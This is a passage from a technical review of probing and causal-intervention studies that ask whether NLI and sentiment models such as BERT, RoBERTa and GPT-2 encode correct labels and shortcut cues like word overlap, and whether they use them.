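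Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction for validity at each layer by grouping the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct labels. This suits their aim of studying what controls the model's judgements, but it cannot show whether the correct label is readable when the model is wrong. Probes trained on the correct labels could test this. The published percentages imply that the cue misled the model on 73 test arguments, so a probe's accuracy on them would have a standard error of up to six percentage points at each layer.

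## Does the last layer hold the right answer when the model gives the wrong one?

When a fine-tuned model mislabels an example, its last layer may not encode the correct label, or the classifier head may fail to pick it up. Delbari and Pilehvar argue that on several hard NLI datasets, the last layer does encode the correct label and the head misses it.

### Separability where accuracy is low

They fine-tuned the base versions of DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI or SNLI, five times each, and recorded the CLS vector after the last layer. For each test set, they trained a new linear classifier on these frozen vectors with the correct labels. They call its accuracy linear separability, although it is ordinary probe accuracy and not the strict property in Cover's theorem. These are the results for BERT trained on MNLI:

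| Test set | Accuracy of the model's own head | Linear separability | Separability of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (mismatched) | 84.4% | 82.4% | 48.0% |
| HANS | 65.0% | 95.6% | 56.2% |
| Numerical reasoning | 42.6% | 97.4% | 51.5% |
| SICK | 56.4% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Negation | 56.0% | 80.1% | 47.9% |
| Word overlap | 59.0% | 80.9% | 48.0% |
| Length | 82.3% | 80.3% | 47.7% |

The 65.0% accuracy on HANS is the average of 97.7% on the entailments and 32.4% on the non-entailments. DistilBERT's head got 9.6% of the non-entailments right and RoBERTa's got 50.1%, but separability on HANS was 91.1% for DistilBERT and 95.4% for RoBERTa. Training on SNLI gave similar results. By separability, HANS and numerical reasoning are the easiest sets in the table, while the negation and word-overlap tests are about as hard as the MNLI pairs they come from.

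To see how this is possible, Delbari and Pilehvar reduced the vectors to three dimensions, which kept about 77% of the variance. The MNLI examples form three regions, one per label. Most HANS examples lie in the entailment region, but the entailments and non-entailments form separate groups within it. The head's boundaries run between the three MNLI regions, so they do not separate these two groups. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder, meaning all of the network below the head, contains the knowledge the task requires and that the head's boundaries are misaligned with it.

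However, they fitted a separate boundary to each dataset. A boundary that divides the HANS examples within the entailment region might also put some of MNLI's entailments on the wrong side. To show that a better head was available, they would have to fit a single classifier to MNLI and HANS together and find that it does well on both.

### Seeds, training data and word overlap

BERT models trained on MNLI with different random seeds score almost the same on MNLI but vary widely on HANS. Delbari and Pilehvar compared a run that scored 67.6% on HANS with one that scored 52.8% and found separabilities of 95.5% and 95.0%. They attribute the variation to the head, which starts from random weights, and think the encoder learns much the same thing every time.

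The encoders probably differ too. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), the researchers took pairs of BERT models trained on MNLI and mixed all their weights in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B.$$

Mixtures of two models that both did well on HANS's lexical-overlap pairs, or both did badly, kept a low loss on MNLI. The loss rose in the middle when a good model was mixed with a bad one. Every model had its own initial head, including those that mixed well, so different heads alone cannot explain this rise. Juneja and colleagues describe one group as sensitive to syntax and the other as treating sentences like unordered sets of words. The labels can still be equally separable in two encoders that differ in this way, so the result counts against the view that only the head varies, but not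 against the view that both encoders contain the label.

Separability on HANS also rose when BERT trained on larger shares of MNLI, from 5% to 100%, and it rose with MNLI accuracy during a single training run. This may be why Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's probe reached only 0.67 on HANS at the last layer of their BERT-large, which had trained on 16,000 pairs, about 4% of MNLI. Their inputs also had a different format.

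In another experiment, Delbari and Pilehvar tried to remove the overlap shortcut from the training data. They sorted the MNLI pairs into 100 bins by word overlap and kept equal numbers of the three labels in each bin, which reduced the data from 392,000 pairs to 235,000. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailment examples rose from 32.4% to 48.8%, but accuracy on its entailment examples fell from 97.7% to 79.1%, and the average fell from 65.0% to 63.9%. They argue that if the overlap heuristic were the main cause of the bias, balancing should have improved the average.

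The results on the two halves suggest otherwise, because a model that stops equating overlap with entailment and learns nothing in its place should gain on one half and lose on the other, as this one did. Balancing also adds no examples that show why word order matters. By McCoy and colleagues' count, only 261 MNLI training pairs have full overlap without entailment, and these are split between two labels. The balanced data can therefore contain at most about 130 fully overlapping pairs per label.

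Separability was low in a test on another task. Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) to decide whether two questions mean the same, then tested it on PAWS, a set of pairs with high word overlap that often differ in meaning. The model labeled most of the pairs as paraphrases, although nearly half are not. Separability was 61.4%, compared with 57.2% for random labels, so the last layer held little that a better linear head could use.

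### Missing information or a missing connection

An earlier paper, *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020), set out two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. According to the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, pretrained BERT lacks some of the necessary syntactic information. According to the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT extracts this information but does not use it, because MNLI has too few examples that show how syntax affects inference. Both hypotheses can be true, for different syntactic constructions.

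The two hypotheses predict different effects of extra training. If BERT has the syntactic information but hasn't learned to use it for inference, a few examples of one construction should teach it to use syntax in general. If it lacks the information, it should need many examples of each construction, and learning one should help little with the others.

To test this, Min and colleagues generated new pairs by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences, and added between 101 and 1,215 of them to the training data. With the largest set, BERT's accuracy on HANS's lexical-overlap non-entailments rose from 0.28 to 0.73, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 0.84. With 405 pairs, BERT scored 1.00 on HANS's subject-object swaps. It also improved on constructions absent from the new pairs, from 0.33 to 0.83 on relative clauses and from 0.41 to 0.89 on prepositional phrases. Pairs with randomly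 shuffled words and random labels did not help.

Passives were the exception. Accuracy on them reached only 0.13 with the swapped pairs and 0.01 with a set of the same size made from passive sentences. Min and colleagues suggest that pretrained BERT may represent passives too weakly for a small amount of data to help.

Delbari and Pilehvar's claim resembles the Missed Connection Hypothesis but goes further by placing the information in the final CLS vector, in a form that a linear classifier can use. The transfer between constructions doesn't show this, because training on the extra pairs changed the weights of the whole network and could have moved information from earlier layers into the last one.

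The classifier could still fail on passives and average 95.6%, because they make up only two of HANS's thirty subcases, one for each label. A classifier that guessed on both and got everything else right would score 96.7%. Measuring separability for each subcase would show whether the errors are concentrated in passives.

### Retraining only the head

The best general evidence for a misaligned head comes from deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). This method replaces a trained network's head with a new one fitted on held-out examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, while keeping the rest of the network frozen.

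*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare ordinary training with methods designed to resist shortcuts, measuring accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and cue. On photographs of birds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, ordinary training scored 68.8% and the best specialised method 90.6%. With new heads, they scored 91.1% and 90% respectively. Across six datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had new heads.

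One of the six was MNLI, with BERT as the network and negation words in the hypothesis as the cue. This evidence avoids the main weaknesses of the HANS result, because the pairs do not come from templates and the scores come from test examples that were not used to fit the new head. But it concerns only negation, and it shows that a network with ordinary training represents the label about as well as one with specialised training, though both may do so imperfectly.

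A shortcut can also harm the representation itself. *Complexity Matters* (2024) likewise finds that the feature a task is meant to test can be read linearly from the last layer, but that networks learn this feature more slowly when an easier shortcut is available.

### What the random labels show

A classifier should get 50% of random labels right on new HANS examples. Delbari and Pilehvar report about 56% for all three models, and explain that accuracy on random labels can exceed chance when a dataset is small relative to the number of dimensions. This happens only on the examples used to fit the classifier.

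The size of the excess fits this explanation. Take $N$ points with $D$ standardised coordinates and random labels $y_i = \pm 1$, and use the simple classifier $w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j y_j h_j$. For point $i$,

$$y_i\, w^\top h_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \ne i} y_i y_j\, h_j^\top h_i.$$

The first term is the point's own contribution to the classifier. It is about $D/N$ and always pushes the point towards its correct side. The remaining sum is noise, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{D/N}$. The expected accuracy is therefore

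$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D/N}{\sqrt{D/N}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{768}{30{,}000}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.16) \approx 0.56.$$

The paper does not include this calculation. For three labels, the same reasoning predicts roughly 50% on the 7,596 numerical pairs and 48% on SNLI's 9,842 development pairs. The reported values for models trained on MNLI are 50.3% to 51.5% and 48.1% to 49.0%. New examples would give 33%. The SICK result doesn't fit, because random labels on its validation set of only about 500 pairs should be perfectly separable in 768 dimensions, but the reported score is 60%. Delbari and Pilehvar may have used more of the dataset.

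It is unclear whether they also scored the correct labels on the points used for fitting. One passage refers to accuracy on held-out data, but another says finding the best boundaries requires the full dataset. BERT's separability on MNLI is two points below its head's accuracy, which would be odd for a classifier scored on its own training points. If they scored only the random labels on the fitted points, the fair baselines are 50% and 33%, and the results are slightly better than they look in the table.

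It would make little difference in any case. In the model of two round clouds used earlier for label probes, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, accuracy on the fitted points is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + D/N}\right).$$

Together with the earlier formula for new points, this means a score of 95.6% on the fitted HANS examples corresponds to about 95.5% on new ones. For numerical reasoning, 97.4% corresponds to about 97.1%, ignoring that the set has three labels. Real hidden states don't form round clouds, but the inflation from scoring on fitted examples would have to be many times larger to matter.

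### Thirty templates with one label each

A greater difficulty, already noted, is that each of HANS's thirty subcases has a single label, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the template. If the CLS vectors of each subcase formed a tight cluster, the dataset would behave like thirty points. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can separate thirty points in general position in 768 dimensions under any labelling. The classes would then be almost perfectly separable as long as the network kept the templates apart. Shuffling labels among individual examples cannot reveal this, but the control described earlier, which assigns one random label to each subcase, can.

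Many templates are easy to recognise from a single word. "Or" between two clauses always means non-entailment, and "probably" and "unless" also go with that label, while "and" between two clauses, "certainly" and "because" go with entailment. McCoy and colleagues' results show how well a model can do with such cues. They trained a model that has no access to word order on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty subcases. It averaged 81% on HANS, with 94 to 98% on the three groups of entailments and 26%, 74% and 100% on the three groups of non-entailments.

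BERT's separability of 95.6% is well above this, which suggests that the CLS vector also contains some information about word order. But word order can help to identify a template as well as to work out who paid whom.

### Numerical reasoning without comparing numbers

The 97.4% on numerical reasoning is even weaker evidence. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found that three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" label 82% of these pairs correctly:

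- If neither text contains one of the phrases, answer contradiction. This gets 1,235 pairs right.
- If the phrase is in one particular text of the pair, answer neutral. This gets 2,532 right and 132 wrong.
- If it is only in the other text, answer entailment. This gets 2,466 right and 1,231 wrong.

In the dataset's published examples, the phrase is in the premise for neutral pairs and in the hypothesis for entailments. The paper's appendix has the reverse, but the difference does not affect the counts.

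A fourth rule would fix most of the remaining errors. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* describes how a program made the pairs. For an entailment, the program changed a number and put "more than" or "less than" before it, so that "350 pounds" became "less than 750 pounds". For about half of the contradictions, it added the phrase but kept the number, so that "$10" became "more than $10". When the phrase is in the hypothesis, the rule can therefore tell entailments from contradictions by checking whether the number changed. If this check always worked, the four rules would label 7,464 of the 7,596 pairs correctly (98.3%) without determining which of two numbers is larger. The separability of all three models is similar, at 96.3% to 98.4%.

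Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, show that a network can also do well on templated pairs that require comparing numbers without learning to compare them. They fine-tuned BERT on sentences with numbers from 30 to 49, then tested it on the same templates with numbers from that range and from others. On the other ranges, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples, far below its accuracy on the original range. They suggest that BERT mostly memorised pairs of numbers. It did better on sentences such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", where what it learned carried over to verbs it had not seen in training.

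### Withholding whole constructions

The same kind of test could show what the separability of HANS means. In the closest experiment so far, McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI plus 24 of the 30 HANS subcases and tested it on the other six, repeating this five times so that each subcase was held out once. BERT averaged 64% on the held-out subcases, compared with 100% when it had trained on all 30 and about 55% when it had trained on MNLI alone.

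Accuracy depended on which subcases were missing together. For six constructions, McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailments and the non-entailments at the same time:

| Withheld construction | Accuracy on non-entailments | Accuracy on entailments |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 97% | 100% |
| Relative clauses | 84% | 100% |
| Adverbs ("probably", "certainly") | 84% | 96% |
| Clauses after verbs ("said that", "remembered that") | 98% | 43% |
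| Main clauses beside another clause | 17% | 97% |
| Clauses after "unless" or "because" | 100% | 3% |

Average accuracy here is about 77%, so BERT learned something that applies beyond the templates, though not to every construction. When passives with one label were held out of training, passives with the other label remained, and accuracy on the held-out passives was 0% in both cases. BERT had apparently learned to give all passives the same label.

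This experiment retrained the whole network, so it does not show what the last layer contains after training on MNLI alone. A test of that, which the paper does not include, would keep the MNLI-trained encoder frozen, fit the linear classifier on HANS without any passives, and evaluate it on passives with both labels, then do the same for each of the other constructions. Withholding only one label could lead to the same error that BERT made. The AUROC on the withheld construction should stay high if the CLS vector represents entailment as such, and fall to around 0.5 if the classifier only recognises templates.

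The best argument that it would succeed is that separability on HANS grows as BERT trains on MNLI, which contains none of the HANS templates. Pretrained BERT can presumably already tell "or" from "and", so a classifier that needed only such cues should have done well before fine-tuning. But pretraining uses the CLS vector only to judge whether one text follows another, which seldom depends on a single word. Fine-tuning on a task that needs finer detail, even one unrelated to inference, might add more information about the sentences' words and structure to that vector, making the templates easier to recognise.

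The contrast with PAWS does not settle the matter either, because those pairs come from varied questions that people wrote, not from thirty templates that a model could recognise. It would be more telling to measure separability on HANS for the BERT trained on QQP. If it were close to 95%, template recognition would be the likelier explanation, since that model never learned to label entailments. If it were far lower, training on MNLI would have contributed something specific to inference.

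## Where is the shortcut itself encoded, and when does it decide the answer?

Suppose a probe on BERT's fourth layer can predict whether a premise contains every word of the hypothesis. That layer then encodes word overlap, but BERT might not use this information to choose its answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that NLI models encode properties that could not have helped with their task.

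### Properties that the task does not need

In one study, researchers trained models on parts of MNLI in which one grammatical property never varies. In one part, the main verbs of premise and hypothesis are always in the past tense, so tense cannot help a model predict the label. For comparison, they also trained the same models on equally large samples of ordinary MNLI pairs. They then froze the models and trained probes to tell past from present tense, or singular from plural, in new sentences of both kinds.

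The models encoded the two sentences separately and were not transformers. The table gives probe accuracies for one of them, a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over all words. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied in training | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
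|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probes did about equally well whether or not the property could have helped the model. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but the probes' accuracy stayed above chance even when the models started from random vectors.

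A network can also retain noise. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of letters as "sentences", and one string entailed another if both began with the same letter. They inserted a "c", which had no bearing on the label, at a random place in half of the strings. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller hidden states.

Unlike tense, word overlap helps to predict MNLI labels, so encoding it can help a network fine-tuned on MNLI. But probe accuracy alone cannot show that the network uses word overlap, and neither can a control task, which tests how much the probe has memorised.

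### Debiased models encode the shortcut more clearly

The readability of a cue and its influence on the answer can even move in opposite directions. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, compared ordinary BERT models with models trained to resist shortcuts. One of the training methods, debiased focal loss, first trains a weak model that mostly learns shortcuts. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability $p_b$ and the main model gives it $p_m$, the main model's loss on that example is

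$$-(1 - p_b)^{\gamma} \log p_m.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an example gets a weight of 0.01 if the weak model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.64 if it assigns 0.2. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes on the final CLS vector to detect three cues: full word overlap, a hypothesis that is an unbroken run of the premise's words, and a negative word in the hypothesis. They used the online code to measure how easily a probe can read each cue, expressed as a compression rate. Each probe sorts examples into two equally large groups, so a label takes one bit without a probe. With the probe, it takes about 0.31 bits at a compression of 3.2 and about 0.20 bits at 4.9. The HANS columns give the model's own accuracy on non-entailments of the matching type.

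| Model, trained on MNLI unless noted | Compression, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
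| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The last three rows show three of the eight debiased models in the experiment. All eight made fewer errors on these HANS pairs than the ordinary model, and the cues were easier to read in them. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 also made the cues easier to read. Debiasing had little effect on how easily other properties of the sentences, such as tense and the depth of the parse tree, could be read.

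One possible explanation is that a network needs to represent overlap to correct for it. When the words match, only their order shows whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and a network that checks the order in such cases would need information about both overlap and order. Similarly, any competent model should represent negation, since "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

The claim that stronger debiasing goes with greater readability is less certain. Mendelson and Belinkov report seven correlations between the two across datasets and cues. Six are positive (0.289 to 0.757) and one is negative (−0.257, for negative words in MNLI). Each is based on six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level on its own. On SNLI, overlap was also less readable in two debiased models than in the ordinary one. The study covers only the last layer, so it cannot show where the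 cue first appears.

### The angle between the label and the shortcut

Singh proposes a way to tell from probes whether a cue is merely present or also affects the answer. If $w_c$ holds the weights of the label probe at a layer and $w_s$ those of the probe for the cue, the measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

$$\lvert\cos(w_c, w_s)\rvert = \frac{\lvert w_c^\top w_s\rvert}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}.$$

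Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, the label probe has weights (3, 1), and the overlap probe has weights (1, 3). The cosine between the two weight vectors is (3 + 3)/(√10 · √10) = 0.6. Moving a hidden state one unit in the direction that raises the overlap score fastest also raises the label score by 6/√10 ≈ 1.9. If the overlap probe instead had weights (−1, 3), the cosine would be 0 and the corresponding move would leave the label score unchanged. Singh expects a cue to do harm when the cosine is high.

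#### What the experiments found

The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Singh studied word overlap in MNLI and two artificial shortcuts added to film reviews from SST-2. One puts positive reviews in lower case and negative ones in capitals, and the other starts positive reviews with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Singh trained the models on data with different shares of shortcut examples and refitted the probes after each tenth of training.

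The next table describes models trained with 99% shortcut examples. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between test examples where the shortcut works and those where it doesn't help. The cosines are approximate ranges from the study's plots.

| Shortcut | Deep-layer cosine, Llama | Deep-layer cosine, Gemma | Accuracy gap, Llama | Accuracy gap, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 0.25–0.28 | 0.31–0.34 | 51 points | 39 points |
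| Speaker prefix | 0.09–0.15 | 0.08–0.14 | 30 points | 15 points |
| Word overlap | 0.10–0.15 | 0.06–0.11 | 15 points | 11 points |

In the capitalisation experiment, the cosine between the cue and label directions in deep layers rose early in training and stayed high. The speaker prefix served as a control because probes could read it almost perfectly but its cosine stayed low. Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction aligns with the label direction, not merely because it is readable.

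Capital letters fit this conclusion, but the other two shortcuts do not. Their cosines cover nearly the same range, yet the speaker prefix lowers Llama's score by twice as many points as word overlap does. Singh also does not define "deep layers", and the study's layer-by-layer plots cover only the SST-2 shortcuts. The study therefore does not show at which layer word overlap and the label align for MNLI.

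Singh then added a penalty to the training loss that discourages this alignment in the last layer. These are the accuracies on test examples where the shortcut gives no help:

| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | +10.0 |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | +10.0 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | −0.2 |
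| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | −0.2 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | +10.0 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | +10.0 |

On MNLI, the accuracy gap fell from 15.0 to 4.8 points in Llama and from 13.0 to 2.6 in Gemma. All four improvements in the table are exactly 10.0 points. The comparison uses a single random seed, so it doesn't measure variation between runs. An appendix shows curves for three more seeds in the earlier experiments, but the plots label them "illustrative".

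In these runs, the cosine for the speaker prefix after ordinary training was 0.007 in Llama and 0.009 in Gemma, less than a tenth of the plotted values. The runs used 10,000 training examples instead of 2,000, and the penalty applies to the last layer, so the figures may not be comparable. Singh does not report the final cosine for word overlap, so it is unclear whether the penalty lowered it.

#### What else can change the cosine

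The probes had few examples: 100 for SST-2 and 500 for MNLI. Llama's hidden states have 2,048 numbers, so the probes can fit noise, and two probes fitted to the same noise can point in similar directions. Suppose the hidden states contain no information about the label $y_i = \pm 1$ or the cue $s_i = \pm 1$, and each probe simply adds up the hidden states multiplied by its labels. In high dimensions, different hidden states are then almost orthogonal, and

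$$\cos(w_c, w_s) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i s_i.$$

This is the share of examples on which label and cue agree minus the share on which they disagree. If they agree on 57% of examples, the cosine is 0.14 even though the network represents neither. Logistic regression differs in detail but can have the same problem. Singh does not report how often overlap and label agree in the MNLI probe set. Random labels with the same agreement would be a useful baseline.

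The cosine also depends on the scale of each coordinate. In the two-dimensional example with weights (3, 1) and (−1, 3), doubling the second coordinate of every hidden state halves the second weight of both probes. The probes make the same predictions as before, but their cosine changes from 0 to −0.41. Layers and models scale their coordinates differently, so a higher cosine in one layer doesn't necessarily mean that the cue has more influence there.

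### Removing a cue from the last layer

A causal test changes the hidden states and checks whether the answers change. Iterative nullspace projection tries to remove everything a linear probe could use to detect a cue. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the cue from the hidden states.
2. Remove from each hidden state $h$ its component along the probe's weights $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

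3. Train a new probe on the changed hidden states and remove its direction as well.
4. Repeat until the probes do no better than guessing the most common class.
5. Give the changed hidden states to the network's own classifier head and measure its accuracy.

If removing the directions that encode a cue lowers accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions, researchers usually conclude that the model was using the cue. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, using NLI pairs where they knew which properties matter.

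In each pair, the hypothesis replaces one term of the premise with another. The label depends on whether the new term is more general, more specific or unrelated, and on whether the context reverses the inference. "The judge saw an elm" entails "The judge saw a tree", but with "did not see" the entailment runs the other way. The researchers removed information about both properties from the final CLS vector of BERT and RoBERTa models. The results below are for a RoBERTa-large model trained on MNLI and another dataset of such inferences.

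| Removed property | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | NLI accuracy before | NLI accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the terms | 80.6% | 40.2% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| Type of context | 87.7% | 41.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| The correct NLI label itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | 79.8% | 78.2% |

By the usual reasoning, this model needs neither property to predict the correct label, and hardly needs the label itself. Only one of the five models in the study lost many points when the label was removed, falling from 80.2% to 63.7%.

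Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the method removes too few of the 1,024 dimensions and that the rest contain the same information, but the probes should then have found it. A linear head with 78% accuracy would be roughly the kind of classifier that the probes were supposed to rule out. The head may use information that a linear probe misses, since RoBERTa's usual head has a nonlinear layer, or the probes may have been poorly fitted.

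They also tried the opposite intervention, keeping only the directions that the probes found. NLI accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the label, for both properties together or for the relation between the terms. It rose only slightly faster with directions for the type of context than with random directions. The random baseline was erratic, since keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy and sometimes left it far lower.

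### How removal can damage a model that ignores the cue

The opposite error is also possible. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that removing a probe's direction can harm a model that never used the cue. This happens when the cue and the label are correlated, because the probe may then rely partly on evidence for the label.

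Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first measures evidence for a contradiction, and the second is positive if the hypothesis contains a negative word. The classifier head uses only the first number and answers "contradiction" if it is positive. A probe that detects only negation would have weights (0, 1), but contradictions often contain negative words, so a trained probe might have weights (1, 2).

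| Pair | Hidden state before removal | Answer before | Hidden state after removal | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a negative word | (1, 3) | contradiction | (−0.4, 0.2) | not a contradiction |
| Without a negative word | (1, −3) | contradiction | (2, −1) | contradiction |

Both pairs had the same evidence for a contradiction, but after the removal the head gives them different answers. Its answer now depends on negation, although its weights have not changed.

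Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use evidence for the label in this way even when the cue's own features would separate the two groups perfectly. Their proof assumes that the probe maximizes the gap between the groups. If evidence for the label also separates the examples closest to the boundary, including it widens the gap. Further rounds of removal cannot undo the damage, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the hidden states.

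They confirmed the problem on MNLI with RoBERTa. They trained a model only on pairs with the same value for negation, so it could not learn the negation shortcut, and removing negation should not have affected it. But its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and the label were correlated in the data used for the removal. Anyone using the usual test would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on negation.

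These results and those of Rozanova and colleagues mean that neither a drop in accuracy nor its absence reliably shows whether a model uses the cue. Kumar and colleagues recommend first applying any removal method to a model known not to use the cue. They expect other methods that rely on probes to fail in similar ways, so Singh's penalty is also worth testing this way.

### Changing the text instead

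Researchers can change the input instead of choosing a direction in the hidden states. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) did this with grammatical gender in Spanish, for example by turning "el programador talentoso" into "la programadora talentosa". Ordinary probes predicted gender from a representation of the whole sentence with more than 90% accuracy, but accuracy was only about 60% when the data also included the altered sentences. Much of the original accuracy must have come from other words that tend to occur with one gender.

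An overlap probe on MNLI could have the same weakness. Short hypotheses are more likely to consist entirely of words from the premise, so the probe might partly detect length. Replacing one word of the hypothesis with a word absent from the premise would change the overlap but not the length.

Editing the text can also show whether a model responds to a cue as it should. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found that NLI models tend to ignore the effect of negation on an inference, and that models with similar benchmark scores can respond very differently to such edits. However, experiments that change only the text cannot show where in the network a cue is encoded.

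### Patching activations

In patching, researchers run the network on two different inputs, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If they predict the change from an explicit hypothesis about the network's algorithm, the test is called an interchange intervention. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) describes this method in its review of causal work on NLI.

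*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used this method to study legitimate reasoning, rather than a shortcut, in a BERT trained on pairs much like the elm and tree example. The 36 locations tested were the vectors of the two exchanged terms and of the CLS token at different layers. If a location stores the relation between the terms, replacing its vector with the one from a pair with the opposite relation should reverse the answer, in a direction that depends on negation. The paper's conclusion that BERT partly follows such an algorithm is based on a subset of pairs that contains 13 of the dataset's 69 distinct specific terms.

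#### Tracing an actor's name through GPT-2

The clearest example of tracing a shortcut comes from sentiment classification. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on film reviews after inserting one actor's name only into positive reviews and another's only into negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% with the name from the negative reviews.

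To locate the cause, they ran the model three times on each of 200 positive reviews:

1. They processed the review with the misleading name.
2. They replaced the name with a neutral one of the same length and stored the output of every attention head and every MLP (the small network that follows attention in each layer).
3. They processed the misleading version again, but replaced the output of one component with the stored one.

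If $z$ is the final vector and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output weights for the answers "negative" and "positive", the score that decides between the two is

$$\mathrm{LD}(z) = z^\top(u_A - u_B).$$

A component matters for the shortcut if replacing its output changes this score. The largest effect came from one attention head in the last of GPT-2's 12 layers, followed by two heads in the layer before it. These heads attend more to the shortcut name than to neutral names, and their outputs make the model more likely to predict the associated label. A second round of patching showed that the information reaches these heads mainly through MLPs, especially the one in the first layer.

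The name is therefore important in the first layer but decides the answer only in the last two. A probe that found the name in layer 1 would locate the start of this route but not the point where the name affects the answer. Although the heads are at the end of the network, Eshuijs and colleagues call the decision premature because the heads take label information directly from the name and not from the review as a whole.

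To measure how much of the effect this route explains, they copied its activations from runs with the misleading name into runs with a neutral one. On positive reviews, this lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, while the name itself lowered it by 19.5. On negative reviews, where the same name helps, the copied activations raised accuracy by 11.4 points and the name itself by 16.6. Other parts of the network must account for the rest.

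Switching off the heads reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the shortcut information than a high probe score would be. But the result covers only one kind of shortcut in a small model, and Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can sometimes compensate for those switched off.

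#### What a patching test for word overlap could look like

Like a name, a "not" in a hypothesis occupies a fixed position in the text, so the same method should work for the negation shortcut. Word overlap is harder to trace because it is a relation between words in two sentences. None of the studies above patches word overlap, but a suitable experiment would need only small changes to HANS.

The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" entails neither "The actor paid the judge" nor "The actor paid the clerk", but only the first hypothesis has full word overlap with the premise. If BERT answers "entailment" to the first and "non-entailment" to the second, researchers could copy hidden states from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. If copying the vector for "clerk" corrected the answer up to layer 6, while copying the CLS vector corrected it only from layer 9, the mismatch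 between "clerk" and the premise would seem to reach the CLS token between those layers.

Another comparison could separate overlap from the identity of the word. The vector for "clerk" would come from a run in which both sentences mention the clerk, so the overlap is complete, and would be copied into the run about the judge. At early layers, the vector probably encodes little more than the word itself, so it would no longer match the premise, and the answer should change to non-entailment. At later layers, the vector may instead encode that the word has a match, in which case the answer should remain entailment.
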